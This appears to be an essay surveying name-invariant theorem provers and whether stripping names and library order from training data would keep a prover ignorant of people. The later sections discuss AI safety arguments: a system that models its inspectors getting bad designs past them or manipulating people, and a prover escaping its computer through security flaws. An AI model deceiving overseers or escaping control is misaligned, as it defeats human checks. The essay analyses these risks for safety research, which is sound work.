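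Here is the toy library with random strings for names:

| Scrambled name | Uses | Arrows in | Arrows out | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qx7 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| m2f | nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| k9d | qx7, m2f | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| v3t | k9d | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| h8w | k9d | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| p5r | v3t, h8w | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Someone who knows the original library can identify two items. Only add has depth 1, so k9d is add, and only add_comm has depth 3, so p5r is add_comm. The strings qx7 and m2f must stand for zero and succ, and v3t and h8w for zero_add and succ_add, but the two rows in each pair are identical. No method that uses only these arrows can tell which is which, because exchanging the two members of either pair gives the same graph.

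The formulas contain more information than the arrows. After scrambling, the definition of addition reads

k9d(n, qx7) = n and k9d(n, m2f(m)) = m2f(k9d(n, m))

A reader who knows what to look for can still identify the renamed items. Here m2f takes an argument and qx7 doesn't, so m2f is the successor function and qx7 is zero. The theorem that mentions qx7 is then zero_add, and the last item is succ_add.

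Some items in a large library can be recognized from their citation links alone. OfNat.ofNat, the most cited declaration in Mathlib, would still be the most cited under a random name. Citation counts can't distinguish between the many theorems that no other declaration cites, but their premises and formulas would probably distinguish most of them.

### Order outside the graph

Scrambling the identifiers in set.mm would leave its theorems in the same order, including where the maintainers chose that order freely. Someone with the original file could undo the scrambling by matching the two files line by line. In Mathlib, the import statements and the order within each file would also survive.

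Some names that look scrambled still contain information about position. In one version of Mizar's library, the power set operation is named k1_zfmisc_1. The "k" marks an operation, the "1" after it is the operation's number, and "zfmisc_1" is the article it comes from. Renaming declarations d1, d2, d3 and so on from the top of a file would also reveal their order, but renaming them with random strings would not.

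Giving theorems random names doesn't change the order of Mizar's official list of articles, so a program can still look up the order there. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) describes premise selectors with a "chronological mode" that uses this list to ignore any proof that relies on facts introduced after the current theorem.

### A network that ignores names

A person can undo the scrambling by comparing the result with the original library, but a prover trained only on scrambled material doesn't have the original. Whether it could still learn what the symbols mean depends on how much it can learn from structure. In *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning*, Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban (2019) built a neural network that learns only from structure.

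Olšák and colleagues designed their model, which ignores symbol names, for provers that work by contradiction. Such a prover assumes that the conjecture is false, then rewrites this assumption and the premises as clauses. A clause is a list of statements joined by "or". For example, "if x < y and y < z, then x < z" becomes "not x < y, or not y < z, or x < z". The rewriting also creates new symbols. "Every number has a larger one" becomes x < s(x), where s is a new function that picks a larger number. Such symbols made up almost 40% of the data they used. No person named these symbols, so a model that relies on names can learn little about them.

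The network receives the clauses as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can each join more than two nodes. It has a node for each clause, each symbol, and each expression or statement within a clause. Some edges link a clause to its statements. Others link a symbol to an expression it forms and to two neighbouring arguments. For 0 + n, one edge joins the nodes for +, 0 + n, 0 and n, in that order, so 0 + n and n + 0 get different edges. The edge also has a sign that records whether a "not" stands in front.

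Olšák and colleagues accept that this representation loses some information. With three arguments, f(a, b, a) and f(b, a, b) produce the same edges, because each contains the neighbouring pairs (a, b) and (b, a).

All function symbols start with the same number, which the network learns in training, and all predicates (symbols such as "<" that form statements) start with 0. The program uses names only to decide which occurrences belong to the same node. Five rounds of message passing then give each symbol a list of numbers that reflects how the clauses use it. A scrambled problem produces the same hypergraph as the original, so the network gives the same output, which makes it name-invariant. The network also ignores the order in which a problem lists its clauses, so it can't learn from that order.

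Olšák and colleagues tested their network on the Mizar theorems from the DeepMath experiments. Each theorem came with about eight useful premises and eight useless ones, and the network had to tell them apart. It was right about 80% of the time on 3,252 test theorems, where guessing would give 50%. Simpler networks had reached 76.45% on the same data.

The network also guided a small prover called leanCoP. After one round of training, leanCoP proved 1,322 test theorems, compared with 908 for an earlier version guided by decision trees. After three rounds, the figures were 1,360 and 1,085, so the advantage fell from 46% to 25%.

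### Guessing names from structure

In another experiment, Olšák and colleagues trained the network to predict the original name of each symbol. They used the correct names in the training theorems only as target outputs, not as input. For the test theorems, the network had to predict every name from the structure of the theorem and its premises.

The network guessed 65.27% of the symbols correctly. Always guessing the most common name, "=", would have been right about 3% of the time. These figures exclude symbols created by rewriting. Including them under two catch-all labels raised the network's accuracy to 78.4%. For symbols in the conjectures themselves, its first choice was correct in 22,409 of 32,196 cases, or about 70%.

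The network named every symbol correctly in 544 of the 3,252 conjectures, or 16.7%. Conjectures have about ten symbols on average, so independent guesses would give roughly 3%. Conjectures with few symbols account for part of the difference. Correct guesses are probably also correlated, since a network that recognizes the subject of a theorem can name several of its symbols.

Many of the mistakes are close analogies:

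| Correct name | Network's guess | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Relation-like | Function-like | 129 |
| Abelian | add-associative | 53 |
| − | + | 33 |
| real | natural | 24 |
| ∩ (intersection) | ∪ (union) | 12 |
| closed | open | 9 |

One test theorem is about three sets X, Y and Z:

(X ∩ Y) ∪ (Y ∩ Z) ∪ (Z ∩ X) = (X ∪ Y) ∩ (Y ∪ Z) ∩ (Z ∪ X)

Exchanging ∩ and ∪ only swaps the two sides of the equation, so the theorem alone isn't enough to tell which symbol is which. The network gave the correct names a probability of about 0.75 and the exchanged names about 0.2, presumably because the premises helped distinguish them.

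In another case, the network replaced every symbol for complex vector spaces with the corresponding one for real vector spaces. The result was a true theorem that is also in Mizar's library but wasn't in the training data. Olšák and colleagues think the network made this substitution because the training data included a large theory of real vector spaces.

The network in this experiment learned from theorems with correctly labelled symbols. The result shows that someone with a labelled part of a library can restore many of the names in the rest. A learner trained only on scrambled names couldn't have produced the word "union", however well it had learned the operation. Olšák and colleagues also chose the test theorems at random, so some probably had near copies in the training set, like those among Mathlib's quaternion lemmas. But the network was given only a few premises for each theorem,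 while someone with a whole scrambled library could use every formula in it.

### Matching concepts across libraries

Another library can also be used to work out what scrambled identifiers refer to. Thibault Gauthier and Cezary Kaliszyk have worked on aligning concepts across the libraries of different proof assistants, where the same concept may have different names. Olšák and colleagues describe the earlier alignment systems as manually engineered, whereas their network finds such correspondences as a by-product of training.

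The basic idea is to compare the properties of concepts instead of their names. Suppose one library contains a + b = b + a and 0 + a = a, and a scrambled one contains

- r4(x, y) = r4(y, x)
- r4(w1, x) = x

Then r4 could be addition and w1 could be 0. But r4 could also be multiplication and w1 could be 1, because multiplication has both properties too. A third theorem might decide between them:

r4(x, t6(y, z)) = t6(r4(x, y), r4(x, z))

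If the two operations are addition and multiplication of ordinary numbers, r4 must be multiplication and t6 addition, since x(y + z) = xy + xz always holds but x + yz = (x + y)(x + z) usually fails. Each match makes others easier to find, and these two also show that w1 is 1.

The method depends on the two libraries sharing theorems. If one author had proved only the first two properties, nothing in that library would distinguish the operations. Different definitions are less of an obstacle. Mathlib and set.mm construct the real numbers differently, but their arithmetic is the same in both.

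### When renaming affects a model

Some models need names only to recognize when two formulas mention the same thing. One example is FormulaNet (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2017, *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*), a network that gives each of 1,906 constants (named items such as + or 0) a separate arbitrary label. If the library's names were scrambled before training, each constant would get a different label, and the network would learn just as well.

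Renaming after training can do more harm. Wang and colleagues tested this with variables, the temporary names in phrases such as "for all n". They trained four versions of a simplified FormulaNet to judge whether a statement would be useful for a proof. They then shuffled the variable names in the validation data, without changing the constants. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements:

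| Input | Original names | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with variable names | 89.7 | 82.3 |
| Tree with every variable called VAR | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Graph with variable names | 89.8 | 83.5 |
| Graph with every variable called VAR | 89.9 | 89.9 |

The versions given variable names depended on them and lost six to seven points when the names changed. They may have learned conventions such as using n for a natural number. The version that used a graph without names lost no points and did just as well as the others on the original data, so depending on names had given the others no advantage.

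The tree without names did worse because it also lost the information about which occurrences belong to the same variable. Calling every variable VAR makes x < y and x < x look the same. The graph keeps this information because all occurrences of a variable share a node, and an edge connects that node to the "for all" or "there exists" that introduces it. Consistent renaming also preserves which occurrences belong together.

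Wang and colleagues also tested a version that used the names of constants but ignored how the formula connected them, and it still reached 81.5%. The names were arbitrary labels, so this score came from knowing which constants appear in a formula, which scrambling doesn't hide. DeepWalk, a method that used only the shape of the formula, reached 61.8%. The gap may not mean that names matter more than structure, because DeepWalk summarizes a graph without being adapted to the task. Olšák and colleagues' network reached about 80% from structure alone, though on different data.

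### Isabelle: names that change from problem to problem

Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer, doesn't use names consistently when it translates goals for external provers. The type of natural numbers may be nat in one problem and nat2 in another, depending on the order in which the problem defines its constants. An empty list can appear as nil_Pr1308055047at_nat. A model that learned labels from one problem could therefore misinterpret them in the next.

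For this reason, Goertzel, Jakubův and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of network as Olšák and colleagues to select premises for Isabelle. They combined it with ENIGMA, a system that guides the automated prover E by learning which clauses to work on. ENIGMA's decision trees replace each symbol's name with its number of arguments, so addition and multiplication both become "a function with two arguments".

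Goertzel and colleagues collected 276,363 problems and kept 13,818 for the final test. Each system had 15 seconds per problem:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| E with its standard settings | 5,903 |
| E with a name-free selector | 6,956 |
| E with a selector that also recognizes common types | 7,066 |
| ENIGMA with the type-aware selector | 7,395 |

The name-free selector accounts for most of the improvement. The type-aware selector isn't fully name-free, because it learned separate information about 2,539 common types, such as the type of natural numbers. It solved only 110 more problems than the name-free selector, and it had also learned from more proofs, so the types may have contributed even less. The selectors also helped other provers. Vampire, for example, solved 7,118 problems with the type-aware selector, up from 6,454.

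The figures may be somewhat high. The problems were intermediate goals from Isabelle proofs, and Goertzel and colleagues divided them at random, so two steps of the same proof could end up on opposite sides of the split.

### MizAR 60: new names for new mathematics

Jakubův and colleagues provide a better test of whether name-free learning carries over to unfamiliar material. Their main experiments used an older version of Mizar's library with about 57,900 theorems. A combination of many provers and selectors proved 58.4% of the test theorems within seven minutes each, without human help. Over 17 months of experiments, various systems proved 75.5% of the library's theorems, often using the premises from the human proofs.

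The 58.4% result also relied on a nearest-neighbour method that compares symbols, which reduced the premises to 512 before the name-free network ranked them. But the network clearly improved on that method. With the same version of ENIGMA, the network's selections led to 1,089 proofs, compared with 870 for the nearest-neighbour method.

Jakubův and colleagues then ran the trained ENIGMA on a newer version of the library with 242 more articles. These contained 13,370 new theorems, and over half of the theorems used terms that ENIGMA had never met. Both systems had two minutes per theorem and received the premises from the human proofs:

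| | Older library | New theorems |
|---|---|---|
| E alone | 22,119 (38.2%) | 3,751 (28.1%) |
| ENIGMA | 34,528 (59.7%) | 5,934 (44.4%) |
| Relative advantage of ENIGMA | 56.1% | 58.2% |

Both provers did worse on the new theorems, which are evidently harder, but ENIGMA's relative advantage didn't shrink, even though it had trained on many of the older theorems. What ENIGMA learned about guiding proofs therefore didn't depend on the names in the older library. The test also works as a chronological split, since people added the new articles after those ENIGMA trained on.

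### The Tactician's Web

Removing every name from a graph can discard too much information. *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge* (Blaauwbroek, 2024) describes a large graph of definitions, theorems and proofs from libraries for the proof assistant Coq. The graph leaves out variable names. In "for all n and m, n + m = m + n", each occurrence of n becomes an arrow back to the "for all" that introduces it. Researchers can train graph networks on this data, and a prover that uses it never has to invent a name for a new assumption.

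Blaauwbroek couldn't make assumptions completely anonymous, however. Suppose a proof assumes that x and y are natural numbers and has to show that x = y. Without names, the two assumptions look the same, so the graph would represent the goal as x = x, which is trivially true. Blaauwbroek therefore replaced each assumption's name with its place in the list, which depends on the order in which somebody wrote the assumptions down and is often arbitrary.

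The graph also keeps the names of definitions and theorems as labels. One reason is that true and false, the two members of the type of truth values, have definitions that are identical apart from their names, so the graph would merge them without labels. Their meaning comes from later definitions, such as those of "and" and "or". Zero and succ are ambiguous in the same way in the toy library's arrows, and in both cases a learner has to look at how other items use the two.

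Even with "and" and "or", a learner couldn't tell true from false, because all the basic laws still hold if true is swapped with false and "and" with "or" at the same time. The learner would need something that treats the two values differently, such as a definition that turns a truth value b into the statement b = true.

The order of the library would remain even if all these labels were removed, because each definition in the graph includes a pointer to the one before it. Blaauwbroek added the pointers so that a prover can work out which lemmas were available at any point. A program can follow them to recover the sequence of definitions in a file, including ordering choices that the dependencies don't determine.

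### Language models and unfamiliar wording

Names matter more to language models, which read them as text. Blaauwbroek points out that a model may lack the exact definition of the symbol + but has still learned much about its intended meaning from other material. Scrambling would remove this help. DAPS would also lose the names it reads in each candidate's text, but it would keep the arrows.

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, measured how much provers depend on how a problem is written. They produced 5 to 15 versions of each of the 488 problems in MiniF2F, about 5,700 statements in all, each with a Lean proof that it is equivalent to the original. The rewrites can reorder parts of a statement, change its notation or apply simple algebra.

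Each prover had eight attempts per problem. It spent them all on the original, all on one randomly chosen rewrite, or one on each of eight rewrites. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Prover and problem set | Original | One rewrite | Eight rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, validation | 78.4 | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, test | 61.7 | 59.7 | 64.0 |
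| Goedel-Prover-SFT, validation | 57.7 | 51.6 | 54.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT, test | 51.7 | 47.4 | 50.0 |

DeepSeek's prover lost 7.3 points on the rewritten validation problems but only 2.0 on the rewritten test problems. Olejniczak and colleagues suggest that its developers used the validation problems to choose between versions of the model, which would have favoured versions suited to the original wording. Some rewrites may also be harder to prove because they are longer or clumsier, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole loss.

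The losses show that these provers respond to features of the text that don't affect whether a theorem is true. Variable names are another such feature, and FormulaNet's results show that a model can learn to depend on them. But the losses don't measure the effect of renaming, because these rewrites change the form of a statement, while renaming a variable changes only its label.

Provers that represent statements as graphs can avoid this problem by design, but Olejniczak and colleagues note that they have been less successful than language models on harder problems. Scrambling would therefore probably reduce performance most in language models, the type of prover that now performs best, at least if developers scrambled the names only after training the model on ordinary text.

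### From mathematics to people

The experiments with Mizar show that structure often identifies a concept. A model that uses structure to work out that the scrambled identifier k9d means addition has learned something about mathematics. This alone gives it no information about the people who wrote the library, because addition would have the same properties in a library written by beings who had never met a human.

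Human choices also survive scrambling, because they are in the arrows and the file order. Once a learner has identified the real numbers in a scrambled Mathlib, it can see that their definition uses Cauchy sequences. It can't tell from Mathlib alone that contributors preferred this construction to another. If it also had a scrambled set.mm, it could match the real numbers in the two libraries and discover that set.mm constructs them from Dedekind cuts. It would then know that there are at least two constructions, but not why the libraries differ.

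A library's uneven coverage could also be a clue. A learner could notice that Mizar's library contains more about real vector spaces than about complex ones, a difference that seems to have affected the network's guesses. To conclude that Mizar's authors were more interested in real vector spaces, the learner would have to know that the library has authors and that they could have written about other things.

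Some names contain facts that can't be recovered from the structure of the formulas. In the symbol-guessing experiment, one of the names the network had to find was "Abelian", which means that the order of addition doesn't matter. A learner can discover this property from formulas such as a + b = b + a, but can't learn from them that it is named after the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel.

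## Could the human order be removed from training data, and would that make a prover safer?

Scrambling the names in a library leaves its file order and the dependencies between its results as people made them. A developer who wanted a prover to learn as little as possible about people would have to change the order too, or the proofs and definitions behind it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a prover could do with the information and how much worse it would be at proving theorems without it.

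### Why keep a prover ignorant of people?

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons for wanting AI systems that don't model people. They use "human model" to mean anything in the system that represents what people approve of, how they think or how they behave. Their main concern is whether people can independently check the work of a system that models them. Suppose a system designs a transport network, and people inspect the design before building it. A design that looks good to the inspectors is probably good if the system models only transport, but a system that also models what inspectors like may produce a bad design that looks good to them.

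Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the inspectors approve every good one. A system that knows nothing about the inspectors gets 10% of its bad designs past them. Out of 100 designs, they approve 50 good ones and 5 bad ones, so about 91% of approved designs (50/55) are good. If the system knows the inspectors and gets 80% of its bad designs past them, they approve 40 bad ones, and the share falls to about 56% (50/90), even though the inspectors are no more careless than before.

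Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people could work out what mistakes they make, which loopholes they overlook and how they would react to its actions. Kumar and Garrabrant expect programming errors to do more harm in a system that knows what people want. If a bug reverses the system's goal, it is better for the goal to be about puzzles than about human preferences. They argue for these claims without reporting any measurements, and they say the case isn't decisive.

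Theorem proving is one of their examples of a task that doesn't depend on people. It has the unusual advantage that a proof assistant's kernel rejects a proof with a gap in it, however well the prover understands its readers. But the kernel can't detect misleading definitions, so a system that writes its own definitions has more room to deceive people than one that only proves statements that people wrote.

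The STEM AI proposal (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) turns the same idea into a training plan. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems from these fields and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. A known gap is that the system could still build another one that thinks about more than these problems. A system that is safe because it never thinks about people also can't help researchers make other AI systems do what people want, though its inventions might make those other systems easier to build.

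In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) rely mainly on checking. They want every powerful AI system to come with a guarantee built from three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification in that model. Producing such certificates takes a lot of expert work, so they suggest training AI systems to do much of it. One example is an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and may only add facts to a formal library. They expect it to learn little about the outside world, which would limit its potential to seek power.

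However, that agent would know more about people than a prover trained only on set.mm. Its training would include mathematics and computer science in ordinary language, and the more detailed plan in the same paper has language models process the literature of both fields. In that literature, researchers explain why a problem matters and try to persuade readers to agree. The order of lemmas in a library reveals very little about people by comparison.

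The guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the prover ignorant. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people needn't understand the proof, only the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023), adding that people must also understand the specification. A prover can't influence people through a proof that nobody reads, but the highest of the eleven levels of verification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for proofs short enough for people to read and check, which gives the prover a way to influence them. The British research agency ARIA took up this line of work in 2023 with Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, and in August 2026 moved it into a wider area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

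### What could a prover infer from the order alone?

Imagine a prover trained from scratch on a library without comments or meaningful names. It could still notice patterns that logic doesn't explain:

| Pattern | Possible inference | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Some subjects have far more theorems than others | the authors valued those subjects | they were easier to formalize, or other results needed them |
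| Authors split long arguments into many lemmas | they could follow only so many steps at once | the language demands small steps, or the lemmas are useful elsewhere |
| Conventions change from file to file | several authors divided the work | one author changed habits over time |

The step size shows how hard these inferences are. A prover might infer from set.mm that the library's authors could follow only one or two steps of logic at a time, when Metamath requires them to record every step. It could separate the authors' habits from what the language requires only by comparing libraries in different languages, and it would still have to guess that the libraries had authors.

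Mathlib also contains a record of things people overlooked or put up with. More than one in six of its imports is redundant, and a prover could work that out from the import graph. This is the part of the order closest to the knowledge of human mistakes that worries Kumar and Garrabrant. But leaving an unnecessary import in a file is very different from believing a false claim, and a prover couldn't tell from redundant imports which false claims people would believe.

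To manipulate someone, the prover would have to know that a person reads its output, that this person can do something it wants, what the person hopes for or fears, and how to put a message into words. It would also need a reason to try. The order of a library supplies none of this. At best, it supports a vague guess that one or more agents with limited patience arranged the material.

People who consider any human trace a risk can reply that the guess itself is dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. The axioms of arithmetic would be true in any world, but the order of Mathlib could differ, so a sufficiently capable system could treat that order as evidence about where it is. It could then look for more evidence, such as in the problems its operators choose. The tens of thousands of free bits in Mathlib's import graph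 don't measure how much evidence there is, though, because a random order would use just as many bits and reveal nothing about people.

The opposing view is that these traces are too slight to matter. Nobody can deduce from the axioms of arithmetic that a physical world exists, let alone that it contains people who can be fooled. A proof assistant only slightly better than the best mathematicians would be extremely useful, so developers don't need to build a system capable of inferring human psychology from the order of results in a file. Supporters of this view can also point to chess programs, which play far better than any person but choose only among legal moves, and have never tried to win by manipulating an opponent. On this view, chess programs are safe because of the limits on what they can do, and giving them information about human players wouldn't change that.

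Critics of this confidence reply that people don't know how to keep a computer system secure even against other people, and that a program that found a flaw in the machine it runs on could escape without knowing any psychology. They may well be right, but that risk comes from the machine's security, which shuffling lemmas wouldn't fix.

The thin-trace view seems the better one for manipulation, at least for provers close to today's. It still rests on argument, because nobody seems to have measured what a prover learns about people from the order of results. Researchers could start with authorship, since Mathlib's public revision history records who wrote each line. They could train one prover on files in their original order and another on shuffled files, then test whether a simple classifier can tell who wrote a theorem from each prover's internal vectors. If the classifier did worse on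 the second prover, the original order would have been carrying information about individual people. That wouldn't show that a prover could manipulate them, because recognizing an author's habits is much easier than exploiting them.

### What could a developer change?

Renaming comes first, because names reveal far more than order does. After that, a developer has several options:

| Treatment | What it changes | Human choices that remain |
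|---|---|---|
| Random topological orders | the sequence of results | definitions, theorems and proofs |
| Merging or splitting files | file boundaries and imports | definitions, theorems and proofs |
| New proofs found by machine | arrows that come only from proofs | definitions and theorems |
| Replaced definitions | arrows from definitions, and many proofs | the choice of subjects, and the new definitions if people wrote them |
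| Generated theorems | the stock of theorems | axioms, definitions and the generator's starting material |
| Self-play from axioms | almost everything | axioms, formal language and training method |

Using a random topological order takes the least work. The developer can draw a new one for each pass through the data so that the prover doesn't learn an accidental sequence. This removes every ordering choice that set.mm's maintainers were free to make, while keeping every dependency between results.

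If the order were abolished and each theorem could use anything that doesn't depend on it, the prover could produce circular proofs. In the toy library, zero_add and succ_add would each be available for proving the other. This is harmless as long as the prover only studies the existing proofs. But if it found a new proof of zero_add that used succ_add, and a new proof of succ_add that used zero_add, each would pass on its own and the pair would be circular. A random order prevents this, because one of the two theorems always comes first.

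Nobody has measured how many proofs a prover would lose if its library were shuffled. One hint is that ReProver's retriever did only slightly worse when it could choose from all of Mathlib instead of only the accessible premises. A shuffled order would still rule out some premises, so the loss from weaker filtering should be even smaller. Selectors like MaSh, which favour facts near the goal in the library, would also lose a useful clue.

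Reordering a Lean library can break proof scripts, because many of them call tactics that search whatever lemmas are available at that point. A developer could avoid this by training on the finished proofs that the kernel checks, but these are much longer. Metamath proofs name every theorem they use, so they still work after any valid reordering.

For a library like Mathlib, splitting files removes more of the human order than shuffling does. If every declaration had its own file and imported only what it used, the import graph would add nothing to the dependency graph. Redundant imports and the grouping by subject would disappear. Merging everything into one file would also remove the groups, but the developer would then have to choose a complete order. Either way, ReProver's retriever would lose the hard training examples it got from premises in the same file.

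Replacing human proofs with machine-made ones can change the dependencies between results. Wang and Deng explain that several earlier groups repeatedly ran a prover on human theorems and trained it on each new proof it found. Developers of current provers do much the same to improve performance, so replacing the proofs may not make a prover less capable. However, the dependencies in theorem statements remain, and a prover can replace only the proofs it finds.

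The new proofs would still cite lemmas that people chose to state. A developer could try to remove these lemmas by writing out each proof in full from the axioms, but the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in set.mm would then take trillions of steps.

### Generated theorems

Wang and Deng's MetaGen adds new theorems to the human ones in set.mm by working forwards from what is already proved. It picks a known theorem, usually one that existing proofs use often, and looks for earlier results that satisfy its hypotheses. A neural network chooses among the matches, and another fills in any remaining variables. For example, one set.mm theorem states that if A = B, then applying the same operation to each with C gives equal results. Taking 2 for A, 1 + 1 for B, 2 for C and addition for the operation gives 2 + 2 = (1 + 1) + 2.

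MetaGen then joins the new step to existing proofs. Suppose it has derived x = 1 from x² = 1 and x > 0, and set.mm already contains a proof that x³ > 0 implies x > 0. Substituting that proof for the hypothesis x > 0 gives the new theorem that x³ > 0 and x² = 1 imply x = 1. To avoid useless theorems that start from a falsehood such as 1 = 2, MetaGen may use a new hypothesis only if the same expression already occurs in an existing proof.

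Much of what MetaGen generates still reflects human choices. Its steps cite only theorems from set.mm, never its own, so people chose the named building blocks. Wang and Deng also trained MetaGen to produce theorems that resembled human ones, which they expected to be more useful. When human proofs were available, it learned to imitate their steps. Otherwise, it was rewarded for theorems that scored as human-like under either a language model or a classifier trained to distinguish human theorems from generated ones. Someone trying to remove human influence would do the reverse, and Wang and Deng included a version that makes its choices at random instead of using trained networks.

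The table shows how many of 2,720 test theorems the prover Holophrasm proved after training on different mixtures. The generators supplied 300,000 theorems for the first row, a million for the second and ten million for the third.

| Human proofs in training | No generated theorems | Random generator | Generator trained to resemble people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 219 | 346 | 357 |
| 2,179 | 454 | 457 | 472 |
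| 21,786 | 557 | 565 | 600 |

Replacing all the human proofs with generated ones cut the number of theorems proved by more than a third, from 557 to 357. Training on 2,179 human proofs alone worked better than training on 300,000 generated theorems. The 219 in the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because a simpler version of the prover, which needs no training proofs and picks theorems by textual similarity, proved 312.

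It is less clear how much worse a prover does when its training proofs don't resemble human ones. The random generator was 11 theorems behind in the first row and 35 in the last, where the other generator could imitate a full set of human proofs. A single change in how Wang and Deng cleaned the training data made a difference of 26 theorems, so a gap of 11 means little. Their work dates from 2020, and a modern generator might do much better without human proofs. Every version also started from human theorem statements, so none of the rows shows what a prover can do without human mathematics.

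Self-play from axioms, as in Minimo, comes closest to removing the human order from training data. People still choose the axioms, the formal language and what counts as an interesting conjecture, but no library order enters the training. So far, this approach has greatly limited what the prover can prove, since the longest proof of any of Minimo's own conjectures had 11 steps. Someone also has to give the prover theorems that people care about if it is to be useful.

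### TaoBench: the same exercises in different definitions

The mathematician Terence Tao has written a Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I* that builds the natural numbers, limits and other basic notions from scratch, often differently from Mathlib. Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *TAOBENCH* to test how far provers depend on one library's definitions. They packaged each of 150 exercises with the definitions needed to state it, then restated every exercise in Mathlib's definitions, using GPT-5.1 for the first drafts. Human reviewers found and corrected 33 problems with these translations. A few pairs still differ slightly because Mathlib has no exact equivalent. The reviewers accepted these only if the exercise's point and proof method were essentially the same.

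Taylor and colleagues tested specialized provers and three general-purpose language models. An exercise counted as solved if any attempt produced a valid proof. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3 | 69.3 | 28.0 |
| The same, without written reasoning | 128 | 38.0 | 54.7 | 16.7 |
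| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3 | 70.7 | 33.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0 | 64.7 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0 | 60.7 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3 | 70.0 | 22.7 |

The specialized provers solved fewer exercises with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's. The average drop was 26 percentage points, or about two fifths of the exercises they could solve with Mathlib's definitions. On the 35 exercises that needed none of Tao's own definitions, they did almost equally well in both versions, at about 67% and 68%. On the 34 exercises that needed ten or more, they solved 53.4% with Mathlib's definitions and 6.4% with Tao's.

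Taylor and colleagues blame unfamiliar definitions rather than harder problems, but the two seem difficult to separate in their own example. One exercise asks for a proof by backwards induction: if a property passes from each number to the one before it, and holds for n, then it holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Mathlib has many ready-made lemmas about "≤". In Tao's version, m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a, and the prover had to establish the basic facts about this relation itself, which would have been more work for a person too. The packages contained what was needed to state each exercise, but not always everything useful for proving it.

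Some of the loss does seem to come from habit. Taylor and colleagues removed Tao's definitions from the prompts, so the statements contained unexplained terms. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B still solved 29.3% of the exercises, down from 41.3%, and Kimina-Prover solved 20.0%, down from 22.0%. Most of the solved exercises used no special definitions or only ones close to Mathlib's. Kimina-Prover evidently made very little use of the definitions when it had them.

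Mathlib's version of a theorem isn't always easier to prove than the textbook version. The squeeze theorem states that a function trapped between two others with the same limit has that limit too. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved it in two of 128 attempts using the textbook ε-δ definition of a limit, and never using Mathlib's more general definition. Two successes are very few, but they suggest that a library's general-first order may not suit a prover any better than it suits a student.

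Provers trained on Mathlib have learned its definitions along with the mathematics. TaoBench shows that they perform worse when the definitions are changed after training, which is a problem for a developer who wants to remove human choices at that stage. TaoBench doesn't test varying the definitions during training. A developer could build the real numbers from Cauchy sequences in one copy of the library and from Dedekind cuts in another, and train on both. The prover might then rely less on either construction, though people would have written both versions.

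The general-purpose models lost less than most of the specialized provers, even with far fewer attempts. Their broader training probably made them better at using new definitions, although they differ from the provers in other ways too. This weakens the safety argument, because broad training is what teaches a model about people.

### Larger leaks than the order

All the models in TaoBench are language models, as are most current provers. Poesia and colleagues note in *Learning Formal Mathematics* that such models can learn from textbooks, online forums and academic papers as well as formal proofs. A prover built on one has been trained on a vast amount of text about people before it is trained on any Lean files, so reordering the lemmas in those files would accomplish nothing. The order matters as a source of information about people only for a system trained on formal data alone.

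Giving up language models would probably weaken a prover much more than any shuffling of its training data. In early work on set.mm, Polu and Sutskever's much larger, pretrained language model proved 29.2% of its test theorems, while Wang and Deng's best prover proved 22.1%. The gap is only a rough guide because the two groups used different versions of the database and perhaps different time limits. Language models have also improved greatly since.

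Formal data can also be about the human world. The Isabelle proofs about seL4 describe how an operating system works, and a program trying to escape from its computer would find that far more useful than the order of theorems in algebra. A developer could leave such material out, but the guaranteed safe AI programme needs provers for this kind of work. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a verifier has to show that a self-driving car is safe, and the world model for that task includes models of people, their preferences and their objectives. The prover would therefore be given a description of human beings even if the developer had removed the human order from its training data.
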